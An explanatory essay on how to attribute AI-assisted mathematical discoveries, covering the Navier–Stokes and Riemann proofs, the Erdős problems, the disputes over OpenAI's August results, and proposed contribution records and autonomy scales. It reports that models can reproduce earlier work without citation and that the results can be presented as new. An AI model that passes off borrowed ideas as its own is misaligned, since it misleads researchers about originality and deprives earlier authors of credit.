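# Deciding when an AI system, rather than its users, made a discovery

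## What has to be decided, and for whom

When people use an AI system to reach a new scientific result, someone has to judge who or what produced the result, or a stated part of it. This judgement is called attribution. The question used to be mostly theoretical, but it now comes up often, especially in mathematics, and the people who have to answer it do so for different purposes.

Two proofs from the autumn of 2026 show how much attributions can differ. In September, OpenAI announced that a large group of AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) credited the agents, although OpenAI's researchers had picked the problem and steered them. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of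 the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, which he had worked out with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) credited Alpöge, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein collected independent checks of the work in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), which names both in its title.

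A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own, including computer code and mathematics. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a document search or a program that runs code, without waiting for a person's instruction each time. Agents can also work in groups and send one another messages.

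Both proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments in enough detail that a computer can check every step. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out. A machine check establishes whether a proof is correct but not who found it, since the result would be the same if Alpöge had written every line by hand or if Claude had worked alone. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certifies the Riemann proof and congratulates Alpöge without mentioning Claude.

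### Four parties with a claim

Up to four parties may have a claim on a result: the AI system; its users, who set it to work on a problem and handle its output; the developer, meaning the people or company that built and trained the system; and the people whose earlier results or ideas the discovery draws on, whether or not anyone cites them.

In the Navier–Stokes case, the users and the developer were the same company. That makes the attribution harder to trust, since crediting the system also advertises the company's product. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had introduced the approach that led to the proof. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

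The contributors are easier to tell apart in a smaller case. *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, published in Monash Lens, describes a search for an object inside the Monster group, an enormous algebraic structure. The mathematician who wrote the article had spent more than two years on the search with collaborators before a colleague, Aluna Rizzoli, found the object. Rizzoli used a much more intricate version of an existing algorithm, generated by an OpenAI model, and ran the computation on a supercomputing cluster for 43 hours. Somebody else had devised the original algorithm, OpenAI had built the model, the model supplied the new method, and Rizzoli put it to use. Rizzoli then invited the earlier searchers to write the paper with him, although they might not have qualified as authors on a strict count of who produced what. The invitation followed the etiquette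 of the field, which is a perfectly good way to decide authorship but doesn't reliably show what the model did.

### The stages of a discovery

Splitting a discovery into stages makes the claims easier to compare. The stages are choosing the problem, having the key idea, searching for the solution, checking it, and recognising its significance. Different parties can lead at different stages, and one party can lead at several.

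People usually choose the problem, but an AI system's work can influence their choice. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its researchers set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on a few easier problems. The agents' success on one of the easier problems prompted the researchers to move more agents to Navier–Stokes.

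The key idea may be much older than the proof. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already learned to stack an infinite sequence of well-behaved fluid motions into a single motion that breaks down. Their construction needed an outside force too rough to satisfy the terms of the prize, so the remaining step was to replace it with a smooth one. How much of the discovery belongs to the agents depends partly on whether that step required a second key idea or only a long search, which is a mathematical question.

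Computers have a longer record in searching than in any other stage, but large numbers can be misleading here. Rizzoli's 43 hours of computing were indispensable, but someone or something first had to work out what to compute.

Computer checking can come decades after a proof. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, recently produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Wiles is still the person who proved the theorem, and Claude did a great deal of work at one stage of a discovery that was otherwise finished thirty years ago.

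Recognising what one has found is the easiest stage to overlook. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that someone had asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Claude's work contained a different new result, which the company calls an "unintended byproduct". Claude offered to write the findings up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, then worked out how the result related to earlier research. Both Claude and the mathematicians therefore helped recognise what had been found.

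Some philosophers would put much more weight on this stage. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that AI proofs have so far failed to give them that insight. The hypothesis is true, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*). If understanding is part of the discovery, the discovery is unfinished, and humans may not finish it alone, since Rubinstein wrote his 265-page working guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems.

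### Kuhn on the discovery of oxygen

Discoveries were hard to attribute to one person long before computers. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the standard example in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He asked who discovered oxygen and when, and concluded that the question has no answer of the kind people want.

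At least three men have a legitimate claim to the discovery of oxygen. The Swedish apothecary C. W. Scheele was the first of them to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and scientist, collected it in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury, and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning materials gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, possibly acting on a hint from Priestley, reported in 1775 that the gas was ordinary air in a purer form. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

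Each criterion for choosing the discoverer of oxygen has a problem. If holding a sample is enough, Priestley has no special claim, because his sample was impure and everyone who had ever bottled air had also held impure oxygen. If the discoverer has to understand what the gas is, Lavoisier may not qualify either. He believed to the end of his life that oxygen gas was a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists dropped the principle of acidity only after 1810, and caloric lingered until the 1860s, by which time oxygen had long been a standard substance. Kuhn argued that discovering a new sort of thing takes time because it means recognising "both that something is and what it is". The discovery can be placed between 1774 and 1777, but any narrower date is arbitrary. *Scientific Discovery*, a later philosophical paper, makes the same distinction, holding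 that Priestley was arguably the first to isolate oxygen but did not conceive of it correctly.

Kuhn allowed one exception. When all the concepts are in place beforehand, finding that something is so and grasping what it is can happen in the same instant. The proof of a famous conjecture comes close to this. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and Lean's library already contained a formal version before Alpöge released anything, so nobody needs to argue about what he and Claude proved or in which month. The open question is who did it. Claude's accidental result of August was more like the discovery of oxygen, because there was no agreed description of it beforehand.

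According to Kuhn, at least one other investigator had seen the glow that led Wilhelm Röntgen to discover X-rays in 1895, but had discovered nothing. Similarly, an AI system can produce an important result among thousands of pages of output, and if no human or machine picks it out, it is hard to say that anyone has discovered it.

### Who decides, and what they ask

Historians can leave the oxygen question open. Other people have to give an answer, and they do not all face the same question.

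Prize committees and journals want to know who deserves credit, meaning recognition for a result, such as authorship, a prize or a patent. So far they have credited people. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins (Krenn and Champion, 2026, *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*). Journals also need an author who can answer for errors, and an apology from an AI model would be worth very little. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, hurried out their own AI-assisted results on fluid equations in September, Buckmaster apologised for the quality of one paper, calling it "AI slop". According to Monash Lens, editorial boards face a flood of AI-written papers and are still deciding how to assess and disclose the use of AI.

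Patent offices ask who may own an invention. In the United States, that depends on who conceived it, meaning who formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Only a human being can legally count as having conceived it.

Forecast resolvers have a narrower job. A forecasting question asks how likely an event is by a stated date, and the resolver, a person or a platform, later decides whether it happened by applying written rules called resolution criteria. Some questions don't require deciding who made a discovery. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof is enough to resolve that question, regardless of who found it. He also shows a betting market on which mathematical problems *AI* will solve, where the resolver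 has to decide whether a mathematician working with Claude counts as AI.

Safety officials in companies and governments need to know whether the system can do the same again. One famous result may or may not show that a system has reached a capability threshold, which is a stated level of AI ability at which a company or government has committed to act, for instance by tightening security. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private firm's announcement that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that might also produce one. Williams answers that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Deciding whose name goes on the proof would not settle their disagreement about how far the ability generalises.

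### Credit and capability evidence

The safety official needs evidence of what an AI system can do, whoever receives the credit for a result. Credit is an unreliable guide to this. Suppose a prize committee honoured Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the Navier–Stokes solution because it judged the decisive strategy to be theirs. Many mathematicians would call that fair. But a safety official who concluded from the award that humans had solved the problem would be badly wrong, because the agents got past the remaining obstacle about 88 hours after their launch. OpenAI released the proof to report on its models' progress and does not intend to claim the prize, so it too treated capability and credit separately.

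The Riemann proof carries the opposite risk, that people will read too much into the machine's share of the work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects to the idea that AI did it alone. He stresses the months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and doubts that current AI could have managed without it. Claude's failed attempt in August gives him some support, but models improve quickly, so it is weak evidence about what they could do in November. Even if he is right, Claude's contribution to the work with Alpöge is no smaller, though we can infer less from it about what Claude could do with an ordinary user.

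Less celebrated results may be better evidence of whether a system can repeat a success. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a comparison from Quanta between Alpöge's long, expert-guided effort and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Hardly anyone outside mathematics could name one of those results. But a system that produces hundreds of results with so little guidance will probably produce more, which is much harder to predict from a single success guided by an expert.

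An AI system's failures are also evidence of what it can do, even when there is no credit to divide. The mathematician in Monash Lens and a colleague, Saul Freedman, solved a long-standing problem about highly symmetric networks in 2026 without any use of AI, because Freedman objected to it on ethical grounds. Two other colleagues then told them that they had tried language models on the same problem and made no progress. Credit for the solution will stay with the two people who found it, but the evidence about the models was good only until the next model came out.

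## Checking that the result is new, correct and not taken from earlier work

A judge should begin by checking whether the result was already known. If it was, the AI system retrieved it, and neither the system nor its users discovered anything. A good retrieval can save people a lot of work and shows how well the system searches, but it doesn't show that the system can do research.

People who say that an AI result isn't really new may mean that the result itself was already in the literature. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that correctly solved a problem which an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered. The mathematicians who made the remark seem not to have known that anyone had posed the problem.

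They may mean instead that only the method was in the literature. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 guess about evenly spaced points in a plane. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, traces crucial ideas in the argument to several earlier groups of mathematicians, none of whom had disproved the conjecture. Most human mathematics relies on known methods too. Earlier work that supplied the method deserves part of the credit, but the result is still a discovery.

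People who say a result was taken from earlier work may mean that the model reproduced somebody's idea without citing it, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". This can happen even in a proof of something entirely new. The paper then needs correcting, and we should lower our estimate of the system more if more of the difficulty lay in the borrowed idea.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

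If a proof passes Lean's checker, it correctly proves the formal statement. The check doesn't show whether the proof is original, since one copied from a journal would also pass.

A correct proof can also answer the wrong question, and checking it in Lean would not reveal this. Feng and colleagues graded 63 of their system's answers as technically correct, but 50 of those were mathematically worthless because the system had read the problem in a way its author can't have intended. In one case the system solved a fairly hard problem exactly as a published paper had stated it, but outside experts then told the team that the paper had misstated the question.

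### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Much of the evidence on how claims of novelty fail comes from the problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. He left more than a thousand, some famous and others little more than passing remarks. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved.

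In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

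Sellke accurately announced that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site only means that he personally doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, that the post disappeared, and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

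Weil described the results of a literature search as ten discoveries. Anyone who had opened the references would have seen the mistake. Bloom thought the search was impressive enough without being described as something else.

### The record since October 2025

Other people made the same mistake while trying to avoid it. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had already settled the question. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes Barreto admitting that this was the second time it had happened to him.

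On January 4, 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. A second AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and repaired some minor errors. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. But he noted that people had located similar results with similar proofs. Erdős had misstated the problem, and the website's users had only worked out what he probably meant a few months earlier, which helps explain why nobody had published a solution. The solution is best described as a small new result obtained by a known method.

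In December 2025, Feng and colleagues went through the list more systematically by running Aletheia, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini, on all 700 problems then marked as open. The agent's built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians judged 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200 as follows.

| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 137 |
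| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Pointed to a solution already in the literature | 5 |
| Solved the problem, but humans then found an earlier solution | 3 |
| Solved one part of the problem for the first time | 3 |
| Solved the whole problem for the first time | 2 |

Five problems therefore count as new, in whole or in part. The team had earlier counted nine, but it dropped four because earlier work turned up in the literature, although their mathematics was sound. So nearly half of the solutions that had looked new to professional mathematicians turned out not to be. The sample is tiny and the problems were obscure, but this rate is a useful starting point for judging similar claims. In August, Quanta Magazine reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so one of the five may since have been reclassified as old.

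The team spent longer on this search than on any other part of the project, including checking the proofs. It says none of the five surviving solutions would make a research paper alone, and thinks it highly plausible that people found them years ago and never bothered to publish. One of the rediscovered solutions was to problem 397, which is nearly identical to a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

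Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises his warnings about how to read it. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones have had almost no attention, so a problem may have stayed open for 50 years without anyone trying to solve it. Literature searches are often incomplete, so an earlier solution may turn up after a result has been called new. People also rarely report failures, so the successes can't be used to work out a success rate.

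In January Tao also observed that the more of the work AI had done, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, while the difficult papers were still largely human work, with AI helping on code, calculations or references. He estimated that AI could solve only one or two per cent of the open problems with minimal help. His observation fit the results that winter fairly well, but the unit distance result in May was an exception, since a model had produced a historically important proof that experts considered worthy of a leading journal.

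By February, according to Scientific American, AI had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October, mostly by finding old papers. Feng and colleagues counted eight problems that language models from all groups had fully solved on their own by the end of January, and three more that they had partly solved. In May another Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had autonomously solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. Bloom's site listed 483 solved problems in January and 565 in August, with 652 still open. Those totals include both new proofs and old ones that had gone unnoticed. The research group Epoch AI (2026) has a cleaner count, based on 68 problems that were open in August 2026. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of them, a quarter, so Tao's January estimate now looks very out of date.

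### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten proofs by an internal version of its model Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing problem. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices. Staff turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean. Within days, mathematicians were arguing about where the ideas came from.

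One proof concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. In *d* dimensions, the balls can fill at most a fraction of roughly 2^(−α*d*) of the space, and mathematicians try to prove this for the largest possible α. The best general value had been about 0.5991 since 1978. The accompanying paper, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, raises it to about 0.6044. In 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the upper bound on density by a factor of around 40, ignoring smaller corrections. The paper credits earlier mathematicians with the general method and with conjecturing the exact rate that the model proved.

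Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says that the paper left out the source of an argument on which its proof depends. The paper presented the argument as new, although it had first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller said that the company was deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others", and that this seemed systematic and pointed to research misconduct. His complaint is about who supplied a decisive step in the proof, but the bound itself is still new, because nobody had improved the exponent since 1978.

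A group is an algebraic structure whose elements combine according to fixed rules. It is called sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate every finite piece of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. For more than 25 years, nobody had found a group that was not sofic. In the dispute over the first such group, the Rényi Institute (2026), where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, has set out who contributed what. Kun had proved that certain networks, which approximate groups of a particular kind, split into well-connected pieces after a negligible change. Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, had shown that a good enough approximation on a single such piece places strong conditions on related groups. Astra found a way to match up Kun's separate pieces and extract one approximation to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. It then chose a group that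 breaks the theorem's conditions, which gives the contradiction needed to prove that a non-sofic group exists.

The manuscript names both earlier theorems as its principal inputs. Critics objected to OpenAI's announcement because it originally said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", even though one of the two earlier papers dates from 2019. OpenAI has since changed the wording. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit and that the company then ignored this in its publicity. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", and MathWorld lists further work on non-sofic groups by Kun, Thom and Fournier-Facio, so the specialists closest to the problem treat the result as a real advance.

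In September Thom raised the possibility that Astra had drawn on the months of conversations he and a colleague had with ChatGPT about the same matching problem. After the August announcement, he had asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data or been available to the system while it worked. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Sellke replied in one line that this did not happen. Thom now considers that answer misleading. In a separate dispute over its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models. Thom doesn't claim to have proof, and Astra could have learned the approach from his published papers. Only OpenAI has the records that could show whether his conversations were used.

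Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders can't currently tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or reproduced someone's work. He says they would need the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the full log of prompts and responses. None of the major commercial models comes with its training data. OpenAI released the model's narration of its thinking for each of the ten proofs, but that is less than a full log. Mossel is right that outsiders can't rule out borrowed ideas, but dates can rule out some borrowed results. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and no one had solved any of the 17 problems by then. The models can't have learned the solutions found since, though they might have learned an older one that nobody has noticed.

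OpenAI has a reasonable defence against the charge of misconduct. It told Scientific American that it takes responsibility for the results, meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper, as is normal. Human authors overlook earlier work too. The proofs also go beyond what they borrowed. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) is gratified that the proof extending his 2016 theorem starts where his paper left off and gets past the limits of his strategy. He had tried the same problem on GPT-5.5 a month earlier, and it had made little progress. That model presumably had much the same literature to draw on, so access to his paper wasn't enough to solve the problem.

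The critics' best argument is that OpenAI had the means to avoid the problem. A person who misses a citation has often never read the paper, but a model may have been trained on it and reproduce an idea from it without any sign that the idea is borrowed. The company therefore needed to search harder than a human author would. Yuen received a draft only a couple of days before the release and hadn't found time to read it. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, held back their much smaller results while outside experts looked at them. The evidence supports a charge of haste and inadequate credit. Misconduct usually implies intent or recklessness, which Miller infers from a pattern that the non-sofic manuscript only partly fits, because it gives credit carefully.

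The paper lists its author as "OpenAI". The announcement argues that putting people's names on a proof the system had produced alone would misrepresent what the system did and what real human intellectual work is. Attributing the paper to OpenAI is clear and may well be accurate, but it has met resistance as a way of assigning credit. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, insists on human authorship. One of its authors, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, calls it "extremely political" of the company to take all of the responsibility and none of the credit. The post adds that the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals, accepts only identifiable humans as authors. According to *Authorship in the AI Age*, most publishers have a similar rule because an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper.

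In its announcement, OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but Miller's complaint is about the citations, and the paper doesn't name anyone who vouches for them. Feng and colleagues think humans should always write mathematics papers because an author has to answer for the attributions as well as the mathematics.

### How to search, and when to expect a claim to fail

A judge without expertise in the field can do much of the following, but will need specialists for the rest.

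1. Write the claim down as a precise statement, and ask someone who knows the field whether it is the question people meant to ask.
2. Find out when the system's training data end, when it produced the result, and whether it could search the web. This shows which earlier sources it could have used.
3. Search for the result in other notation, in other languages, and as a special case of more general theorems. Include competition problems and archived web pages. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems a test called First Proof, using results they had not yet published, and a partial proof of one of them turned up in an archived copy of the setter's own website. Language models are good at this kind of search if one asks them for references instead of a proof.
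4. Break the proof into its main steps and search for each one separately. A search for the theorem alone would not have led anyone to Miller's 2016 argument.
5. Read the log of the system's work for signs that it looked up the answer. Feng and colleagues did this for their three rediscovered solutions and found no direct copying, but a clean log can't exclude something the model absorbed in training.
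6. Send the proof to the authors of the closest earlier papers, and give them weeks to read it.
7. Record the finding with a date, for example "no earlier proof found by December 2026; main method from Kun and Thom", and change it if someone finds an earlier source.

Some claims deserve suspicion even before the search for earlier work begins. The clearest warning sign is that the only evidence that a problem was open is a label in a database. Another is a short, standard proof that settles a question few people have worked on, because anyone who found it earlier may not have thought it worth publishing. An announcement that nobody has made progress for decades is also suspect if it includes no discussion of recent papers in the field.

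A model's report that it found no earlier work is weak evidence that a result is new. Mossel points out that users, rather than models, usually declare a discovery, after the model reports that its search found nothing. Claims that only the developer has checked also need care. One proof from the company Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*.

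A claim that a result is new is much safer when people who know the problem well still thought it was open. Yuen had spent years on quantum parallel repetition, and the missing theorem was one of his favourite problems, so he would probably have heard if somebody had already proved it.

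## Recording what the humans and the AI system each did

Once a result has been confirmed as new and correct, the judge needs to know who did which part of the work. A contribution record sets this out stage by stage, with evidence. It should contain the full prompts, any hints and corrections people gave, who wrote the automatic scorer if there was one, the number of failed attempts, the amount of computing used, and who picked the winning output.

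An unsupported statement from the people involved isn't enough, because they have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide AI's part. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the main paper on Google DeepMind's Aletheia, point out that AI's proponents gain from exaggerating its abilities, and that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating AI's part in their own work. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, describes the opposite temptation to hide AI's part and keep all the credit. He cites a study of 950,000 papers, mostly in computer science, which estimated that 9–16% involved AI, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. Exaggeration is probably the bigger danger with spectacular results, and concealment with routine ones.

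### How missing items bias the judgement

Without the prompts, a judge has to rely on other people's descriptions of them. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported that Liam Price solved Erdős problem 1196 by giving GPT-5.4 Pro the problem statement "without other information". A commenter in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a forum thread started by the user pr337h4m, copied out the prompt, which shows that Price also told the model not to search the internet, called the task a test of creative proof-writing, and warned that the argument might need novel elements. None of this is a mathematical hint, so the magazine was nearly right, but nobody could have known that without seeing the prompt.

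Leaving out hints and corrections usually makes the AI system look more independent than it was. Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI admitted humans had guided its answers to the First Proof test but did not disclose how. The guidance could have been anything from "try again" to the crucial lemma. The record should include even prompts as simple as "try again". In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that Price and Barreto routinely feed ChatGPT's proofs back to it until it finds no more errors.

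Omitting this record can also give the humans too much credit. In one of the Aletheia projects, the system outlined a strategy for proving a hard inequality, and two mathematicians turned the outline into a proof, in places keeping only the system's statements and finding their own arguments for them. Without a record, readers of their paper would have had no reason to suspect that the strategy came from an AI system.

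In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), language models propose changes to a piece of code, a program called an automatic scorer rates the new versions, and the system keeps the better ones and builds on them. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number *n*, but scored it only on perfect squares. It found the best possible answer for every perfect square but for only some of the other numbers. Whoever writes the scorer therefore decides much of what the system will find, and a judge who doesn't know that a person wrote it will credit that person's work to the machine.

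If the record omits how much computing the system used, people may overestimate what an ordinary user could get from it. Aletheia's solution to the seventh First Proof problem took about ten times as much computing as any solution the team had seen before. Results also depend on how the agent is built. In the team's test, Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model, solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice as much computing per problem as Aletheia.

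### One success from 200 attempts

Failed attempts are the easiest item to leave out, and their omission can do the most damage. Suppose a team runs a system once on each of 200 open problems of similar difficulty. A mathematician reads all 200 answers and finds one correct proof, which the team publishes.

Suppose an AI system succeeds once in 200 attempts, and a reader starts out treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If she hears only about the success, she will assume the team made one attempt, and her estimate of the system's chance of solving the next problem should be (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%. If she knows about all 200 attempts, her estimate should be (1 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 1%. Leaving out the 199 failures makes the system look about 67 times as reliable. A much weaker system would sometimes have a success to publish too. With a true success rate of 0.1%,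 the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

It also matters who or what identified the correct proof among the 200 attempts. If the mathematician needed an hour to check each answer, the proof took 200 hours of expert work, and the system couldn't have delivered it alone. But if the system wrote its proofs in Lean and the formal statements were right, a computer could have rejected the 199 failures. At $10 an attempt, the developer could then expect a new proof for roughly every $2,000 it spent. The success rate is the same in both cases, but the second is much stronger evidence of what the system can do without people.

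Aletheia's success rate on the Erdős problems depends heavily on the denominator. Thirteen of its answers correctly addressed the intended question. Feng and colleagues report this as 6.5%, dividing by the 200 answers that people could grade. Dividing by all 700 problems gives 1.9%. The 6.5% figure is useful for deciding how far to trust an answer the system offers, and the 1.9% figure for estimating how many open problems it can solve.

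The same team proposes a short contribution record called a human–AI interaction card, which lists the human prompts and the system's responses in order, with a link to the full text. The card for a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, lists three human questions and three fully correct answers. But the paper came from a wider benchmarking effort in which the system made no progress by itself on most of the problems, and the card leaves out those problems. It is a good record of how the result came about, but it would need to include failures before anyone could use it to estimate a success rate.

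### Three scales and a list of conditions

Several groups have proposed scales that reduce a record to a grade. Feng and colleagues grade each mathematical result twice, once for autonomy and once for significance. The autonomy grades are:

- **H, primarily human.** People produced the core mathematics. The AI system at most helped with such things as literature searches or routine proofs.
- **C, collaboration.** Both sides contributed something essential.
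- **A, essentially autonomous.** The system generated the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though people may have posed the question and written the paper.

If a model's output only leads a mathematician to an idea, the result is still rated H, even if the research might never have happened without that output.

The significance scale runs from Level 0 to Level 4. A Level 0 result would suit a student competition or a doctoral exercise, and a Level 1 result is new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 covers almost everything that respectable journals publish, Level 3 is for work at the standard of the top five general journals, and Level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The team graded the eigenweights paper A2. In March 2026 the team knew of no autonomous result close to Level 3, but the disproof of the unit distance conjecture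 two months later probably belongs at that level.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades the system instead of the result, with experimental science mainly in mind.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Carries out the calculations and searches people ask for | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
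| 1: Task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data or optimising a given function | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
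| 4: Research programme | Forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field and pursues them | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing that the discovery depends on |

King wants people to report autonomy separately from reliability and significance, because a Level 3 system may discover something important while a Level 5 system produces worthless results.

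In a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi assigns a form of credit to each of his four levels. A tool, such as AlphaFold, executes computations that people specify, and gets a citation or a mention in the methods section. An assistant suggests options for a human to choose from, and gets an acknowledgement. A collaborator generates hypotheses and designs experiments, which humans then validate, and gets a structured contribution statement. An autonomous discoverer does independent research from start to finish, and the paper must include a section on the AI's contribution and name people who answer for the work. The system is never an author. The contribution statement has to identify the system, its role, the human validation and the known limitations, but it doesn't have to give the number of failed attempts.

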